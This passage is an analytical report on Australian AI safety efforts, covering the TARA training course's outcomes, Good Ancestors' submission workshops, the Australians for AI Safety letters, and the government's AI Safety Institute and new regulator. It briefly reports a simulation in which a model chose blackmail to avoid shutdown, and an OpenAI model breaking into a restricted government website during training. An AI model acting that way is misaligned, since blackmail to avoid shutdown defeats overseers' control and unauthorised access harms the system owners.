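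The graduates estimated how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum alone. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 put their chances at 30% or lower. On these estimates, about eight of them would have finished without TARA and eleven would not. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring a counterfactual effect, but it relies on guesses about what they would have done otherwise. They had just spent three months on a course they liked, so they might give it too much credit. Their estimates were also for the full curriculum, and TARA had taught them only part of it.

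By the time of the report, one graduate had accepted a place in a research programme and three had found part-time AI safety roles through their projects. Six months after the course, the organisers counted two published pieces of research. The target was for more than a quarter of projects to be of publishable quality, which would have required five. Some unpublished projects may have been good enough, so the count doesn't show that the course missed its target.

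### What happened to the graduates

In mid-2026 TARA announced that 60% of the 2025 graduates it had surveyed (nine of 15) had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Its only 2025 intake produced 19 graduates, so the figure leaves out four.

| Assumption | Fellowship or AI safety role | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked graduates only | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| None of the four untracked graduates had one | 9 of 19 | 47% |
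| All four untracked graduates had one | 13 of 19 | 68% |
| Everyone admitted, with none among the untracked or those who left | 9 of 21 | 43% |

People with good news are usually more willing to answer a follow-up survey, so the true share is more likely to be below 60% than above it. The figure also doesn't show whether TARA met its target for AI safety roles, because the nine include people who got fellowships, some of which are part-time training programmes. The organisers reported roles and fellowships separately after six months, at 29% each, but have given only a combined figure for the full year.

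Even a complete survey would not show how many of these people TARA had helped. Participants chose to apply, and the organisers then chose those with the strongest applications. Both steps favour people who were already likely to succeed. A good programmer who will give up 14 Saturdays to study AI safety might well have found a fellowship without the course. The published figures are consistent with TARA having made the difference for three of the nine people, if six would have found one anyway, or for eight, if only one would have.

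The usual remedy is a comparison group, and TARA could form one at almost no cost by asking the 25 people it turned down in 2025 what they were doing a year later. This would probably make the course look more effective than it is, since the rejected applicants presumably had weaker applications. It would be fairer to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, or to allocate the last few places by lottery. One cohort of 21 is too small for either method to show much, but several cohorts combined might be large enough.

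Under random allocation, a strong applicant might lose a place to a slightly weaker one. Organisers who believe there is little time left to make AI safe may not want to accept that. But they are also asking donors to pay for more rounds, and those donors have to choose between TARA and other ways of training researchers.

### Expansion in Asia

Kyriacos announced in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes* that TARA had accepted about 75 people for its first round of 2026, more than three times the 2025 intake, across Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Nine places were still open some weeks after the application deadline, so TARA may have been short of suitable applicants as well as money. The advertised topics again included reinforcement learning.

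TARA now runs twice a year, from March to June and September to December, according to *Getting into AI Safety*, the listing for an online talk by Kyriacos. For the second round of 2026, the organisers invited applications from twelve cities: the six from the first round, plus Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland. They planned to run cohorts only where they had enough strong applicants.

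The larger course relies less on favours. TARA advertised for a teacher at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that comes to about A$14,560, more than three-quarters of the cost of the 2025 course. In the first round of 2026, each teaching assistant was to look after about 26 people. A teacher with the same number of participants would cost about A$560 per participant, not counting lunches, computing and the organisers' pay.

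Gardner-Challis and Castaing believe TARA could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. Two rounds the size of the first 2026 round would train fewer than 170. Most of the new cities are outside Australia, and few will have a local community like those in Sydney and Melbourne, where the first graduates could go to a monthly meetup and, in Sydney, use a shared office.

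## Submission workshops and the Australians for AI Safety letters

Many people who come to an AI safety meetup will never work in the field, but they can still write to the government about it. Good Ancestors, the charity that Greg Sadler leads, explains which inquiry is open, what it can change and what to ask for. The EA and AI safety groups provide rooms, an audience and people who might sign an open letter. Sadler knows how officials handle such letters because he spent 15 years in the public service, including at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

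Good Ancestors also coordinates Australians for AI Safety, the campaign named on the letters. Sadler is the charity's chief executive and the campaign's spokesperson, so the two are not independent sources. The charity has some standing outside the movement, as the federal industry department lists it among the Australian contributors to the *International AI safety report 2026*, in which independent experts survey the science for governments.

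### Inside a workshop

A submission is a written response to a public consultation or inquiry. Anyone can send one, but most people don't know when a consultation is open. The discussion papers are also long, and a workshop reduces the work to one evening.

On Monday 30 September 2024, EA Sydney and Good Ancestors held a submission workshop at the office of Humanitix, a ticketing charity, from 5:30 to 7:30 pm. The government was asking how it should define and regulate high-risk AI, and submissions closed that Friday. According to Luke Freeman's invitation, Sadler would give a short presentation on the consultation, hand out draft materials, and help participants write their own responses. Participants would also help each other and did not need to prepare anything.

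Freeman called this potentially "one of the most impactful ways to spend your Monday evening". It takes little time, but the benefit depends on whether officials learn anything from one more response. They are less likely to if people copy the draft materials, since officials can treat fifty similar submissions as one opinion. A software engineer or nurse who adds an example from work gives them new information.

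### What the 2023 figures show

Good Ancestors held the first round of workshops in July 2023, online and in several cities, including Brisbane and Perth. The government had published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI and wanted comments by 26 July. Good Ancestors gave participants a guide with example answers, and drew its policy ideas from two public databases and from experts.

About 50 people had attended the submission workshops when the organisers published *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* in 2023. The announcement reported that about 75% of people were likely or very likely to make a submission (a chance above 80%), and that about 70% would have been unlikely or very unlikely to make one without the workshop (a chance below 20%).

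If the percentages cover all 50 people who came, about 37 expected to make a submission and 35 thought they probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Since those numbers add up to 72, at least 22 people must belong to both groups, and at most 35 do. By their own estimates, each of these people went from less than a 20% chance of making a submission to more than an 80% chance, so even 22 of them should have produced at least 13 extra submissions.

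The organisers did not report how many people answered the questions. If only 30 did, the overlap falls to between 13 and 21 people. More importantly, respondents were stating intentions, and people who have just spent an evening with helpful organisers may overestimate what they will do by the end of the month. Nobody could yet count the submissions, because the deadline had not passed and one workshop was still to come. Emailing participants in August to ask whether they had sent a submission would have given a much better figure.

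### Letters from Melbourne students

On 8 May 2025, five days after the federal election, the University of Melbourne's student EA club and RAID, the student AI club, held a simpler event, a 90-minute evening for people to write to their political representatives. Sadler joined by video to discuss the state of AI policy and give advice on writing, according to UMSU's *AI Safety Political Advocacy* (2025).

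A letter to an MP has no set questions or deadline, so a student can write about whatever seems most worrying. But the MP may not be working on AI at all, whereas a consultation submission goes to the officials drafting the policy. The club has not published how many people came or how many letters they sent.

### From a plea to two demands

The campaign has sent its main appeals to a minister, a Senate inquiry, election candidates and then the ministers who took over after the election.

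| Date | Addressee | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Ed Husic, industry and science minister | Individuals and organisations with AI expertise | Recognise catastrophic risks, address them alongside known risks, work on international governance and support safety research |
| 2024 | Senate inquiry into adopting AI | More than 40 experts | An AI safety institute |
| March 2025 | Election candidates and the next government | Hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens | An AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI |
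| May 2025 | Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the new ministers | Hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens | The same institute and Act |

The 2023 letter was mostly a request for attention. In Australians for AI Safety's press release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Sadler complained that Husic dismissed the possibility of existential harm as "darkly negative". The release also quoted people from the local groups. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, wasn't sure AI was an existential risk but wanted sensible precautions in case it was. A participant in a Melbourne forum was disappointed that the 42-page discussion paper didn't mention the subject.

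By 2024 the campaign had a more concrete demand, a national AI safety institute. It is easier to check whether a country has an institute than whether a minister takes a risk seriously. Sadler gave evidence to the Senate inquiry, as did Soroush Pour, whose company, Harmony Intelligence, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A Microsoft executive also spoke in favour of an institute. After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on theirs, Senator Pocock said "That seems very doable to me", according to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*.

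The signatories of the 2025 election letter demanded an AI Act. They wanted the next parliament to legislate the mandatory guardrails on which Husic had consulted. *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, a release that the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted, compared AI with aviation. Australians fly because they trust the safety rules, and the campaign hoped AI rules would create similar trust.

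Anyone could sign, and the website had a scorecard showing where the candidates in each electorate stood on the institute and the Act. Visitors could email candidates who had not given a position. The organisers thought there was about a 40% chance that no party would win a majority, in which case promises from independents and small parties could have been valuable. Labor won easily, so those promises mattered less.

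On 14 May, Ayres's first day as industry minister, the campaign sent him the experts' letter. Tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard, according to Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025). That is a large audience for a small campaign, but it doesn't show that the scorecard changed any votes or candidates' positions. A white paper from Good Ancestors added proposals such as hosting the next international AI summit. Michael Kerrison, who organises AI safety events in Melbourne and New Zealand, said in the same release that he had left his job to work on AI governance.

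The campaign has since found allies outside AI research, including in churches, which can reach many people who would never attend an EA event. Two synods of the Uniting Church in Australia, covering Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania, worked with Good Ancestors, Australians for AI Safety and the advocacy group Global Shield to offer church members postcards and a template email to Ayres.

### An institute without an AI Act

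The government met one of the two demands six months after the May letter. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, released on 25 November 2025, Ayres and Charlton promised a body that would assess new AI capabilities, share information and advise where laws needed to change. Their release described AI mainly as an economic opportunity that people would accept only if they felt safe.

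The National AI Plan followed in December and did not include an AI Act. Its section on risk, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, builds on existing law and leaves each regulator responsible for its own sector. The institute studies "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build a model and what it can do, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses it. The plan left room for new laws if these arrangements proved inadequate.

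In 2026 the government chose Kate Conroy to run the institute. She is a philosopher who also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. Paul Salmon, a professor who had publicly supported the 2025 election letter, became the institute's safety science research lead in July.

Charlton gave the fullest account of the government's position that month at the AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney. The two-day event for researchers, officials, companies and civil society cost $595 to attend, according to the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026*. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton divided the government's work into near-term problems, such as unsafe chatbots and unfair automated decisions, and risks from the most advanced systems, including misalignment, in which a system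 pursues goals its developers did not intend. He described a simulation in which a model chose blackmail in 96% of trials to avoid a shutdown. Three years earlier, the campaign had complained that the responsible minister wouldn't discuss such risks.

By then the institute was testing advanced models with technical partners and had agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts. It was studying how groups of AI agents can cause problems that no single agent would, and how people can supervise very capable systems. But Charlton emphasised that it was not a regulator. He argued that existing agencies could act faster than a new one because they already understood their sectors.

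The government changed its mind within four months. In June an OpenAI model had broken into a restricted part of a government health statistics website during training. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and mandatory rules for companies developing the most advanced models.

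These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator will be able to impose large penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including one to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The proposed law is narrower than the Act the campaign wanted, which would have covered high-risk AI generally, but it applies to the systems that worry the campaign most.

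### How much the campaign contributed

In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs. The government's own announcement doesn't mention these campaigners.

The government had other reasons to create the institute. In May 2024 Australia had joined an international commitment in Seoul to create or expand AI safety institutes, and Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan were already doing so. Information Age reported that the Business Council of Australia and the Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering had also asked for an institute. The Business Council represents large employers, and a government that wants companies to adopt AI would probably listen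 to it. PauseAI's Australian branch counts the institute as one of its three main policy goals, so both it and Australians for AI Safety can claim the institute as a success.

The Seoul commitment alone produced nothing for 18 months. During that time the campaign kept reminding ministers that Australia was the only signatory that had not met it. These reminders may have brought the decision forward or stopped the government from quietly dropping the commitment. It seems less likely that they persuaded a government that would otherwise have refused.

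The election letter gave the institute and the Act similar prominence, but the government created the institute and left the Act out of its plan. This suggests that the existing promise and business support mattered more than the signatures. Or the government may have chosen the institute simply because it costs less and annoys fewer companies.

The campaign's contribution to the new regulator is harder to see. It had asked for binding rules in March 2025, but the government had not announced any when OpenAI reported the breach in September 2026. It announced them about two months later, and White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes them as a response to the breach. Earlier advocacy may have made ministers more familiar with the options, but others were advising them too. The philanthropic Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report*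 describes a meeting of AI experts at Parliament House in May 2026 that Ayres, Charlton and the deputy prime minister attended.

### Present harms and a small budget

Some critics think concern about distant catastrophes takes attention from harms that already exist. In Britain, a House of Lords inquiry concluded that existential risk "should not distract policymakers from immediate priorities", according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Mark Neely, a Sydney technology adviser, makes a related argument about new laws in *AI regulation* (2026). He would enforce existing laws on computer misuse, negligence and disclosure, because rules are hard to remove if governments write them before anyone agrees on what can go wrong. His point about timing is fair, but under existing law, OpenAI did not warn the government promptly.

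The 2023 letter asked the government to address catastrophic risks alongside known ones, so the campaign doesn't want ministers to ignore scams or deepfakes. When the government announced the institute, Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had helped organise the 2023 submissions, said it must focus on severe or even catastrophic harm. Conroy plans to work on present harms too, especially those that affect marginalised people. An institute with limited money and few staff can't do both thoroughly.

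Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, questions whether the institute has enough money. Its budget is A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7.4 million a year. According to Weatherall's *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), Canada's institute has about A$10 million a year and Singapore's about A$11 million. Britain allocated around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Speakers at the AI Safety Forum strongly supported a larger budget for Australia, but people who pay to attend such an event are likely to favour one.

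Weatherall also wants a legal duty of care for online services and wider access to digital technology. She thinks the government should do more about both present harms and future risks.

Others complain that the government is too slow. The Senate inquiry that received the experts' joint submission reported in November 2024, and the government took until April 2026 to reply. Jay, of the Sydney AI Safety Space, wrote that this was far too slow for such a fast-changing field. Henry Fraser, of the Queensland University of Technology's law school, sees a pattern of "drift, fragmentation and delay" in AI policy generally.

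Only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute or the National AI Plan, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026*. After reading a basic description, most thought both could be effective.

### The 2026 parliamentary inquiry

Local groups were most recently able to make submissions to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, an inquiry by members of both houses of parliament. Submissions closed on 14 September, and AIS ANZ's online panel was for people who wanted to write one. The panel had much the same purpose as the workshops Good Ancestors ran in 2023, although a panel gives people less individual help than a workshop where everyone is writing.

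The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reports that the committee then called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft to appear in early October. By 13 October, the committee had sent the government a letter with early recommendations. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports that one senator was concerned about political interference, amid accusations that the government had vetted the letter.

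Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* that the committee should have asked OpenAI's Jason Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes an awkward hearing on 21 October at which the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, asked why Walsh hadn't provided some. Advocates might help a committee more by sending it a short list of good questions before a company appears than by writing another general submission.

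Albanese announced the AI safety regulator about two weeks before news of the committee's final report. People who wrote in September could therefore have influenced that decision through the October letter or the hearings, but not through the report. The report has more than 40 recommendations, which cover the regulator, payment for artists whose work trains AI, and consultation with workers before employers introduce AI.

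The government is still considering the recommendations, and none is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. One is to set up a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI. If the government agrees, local groups will have somewhere to send submissions after this inquiry ends.
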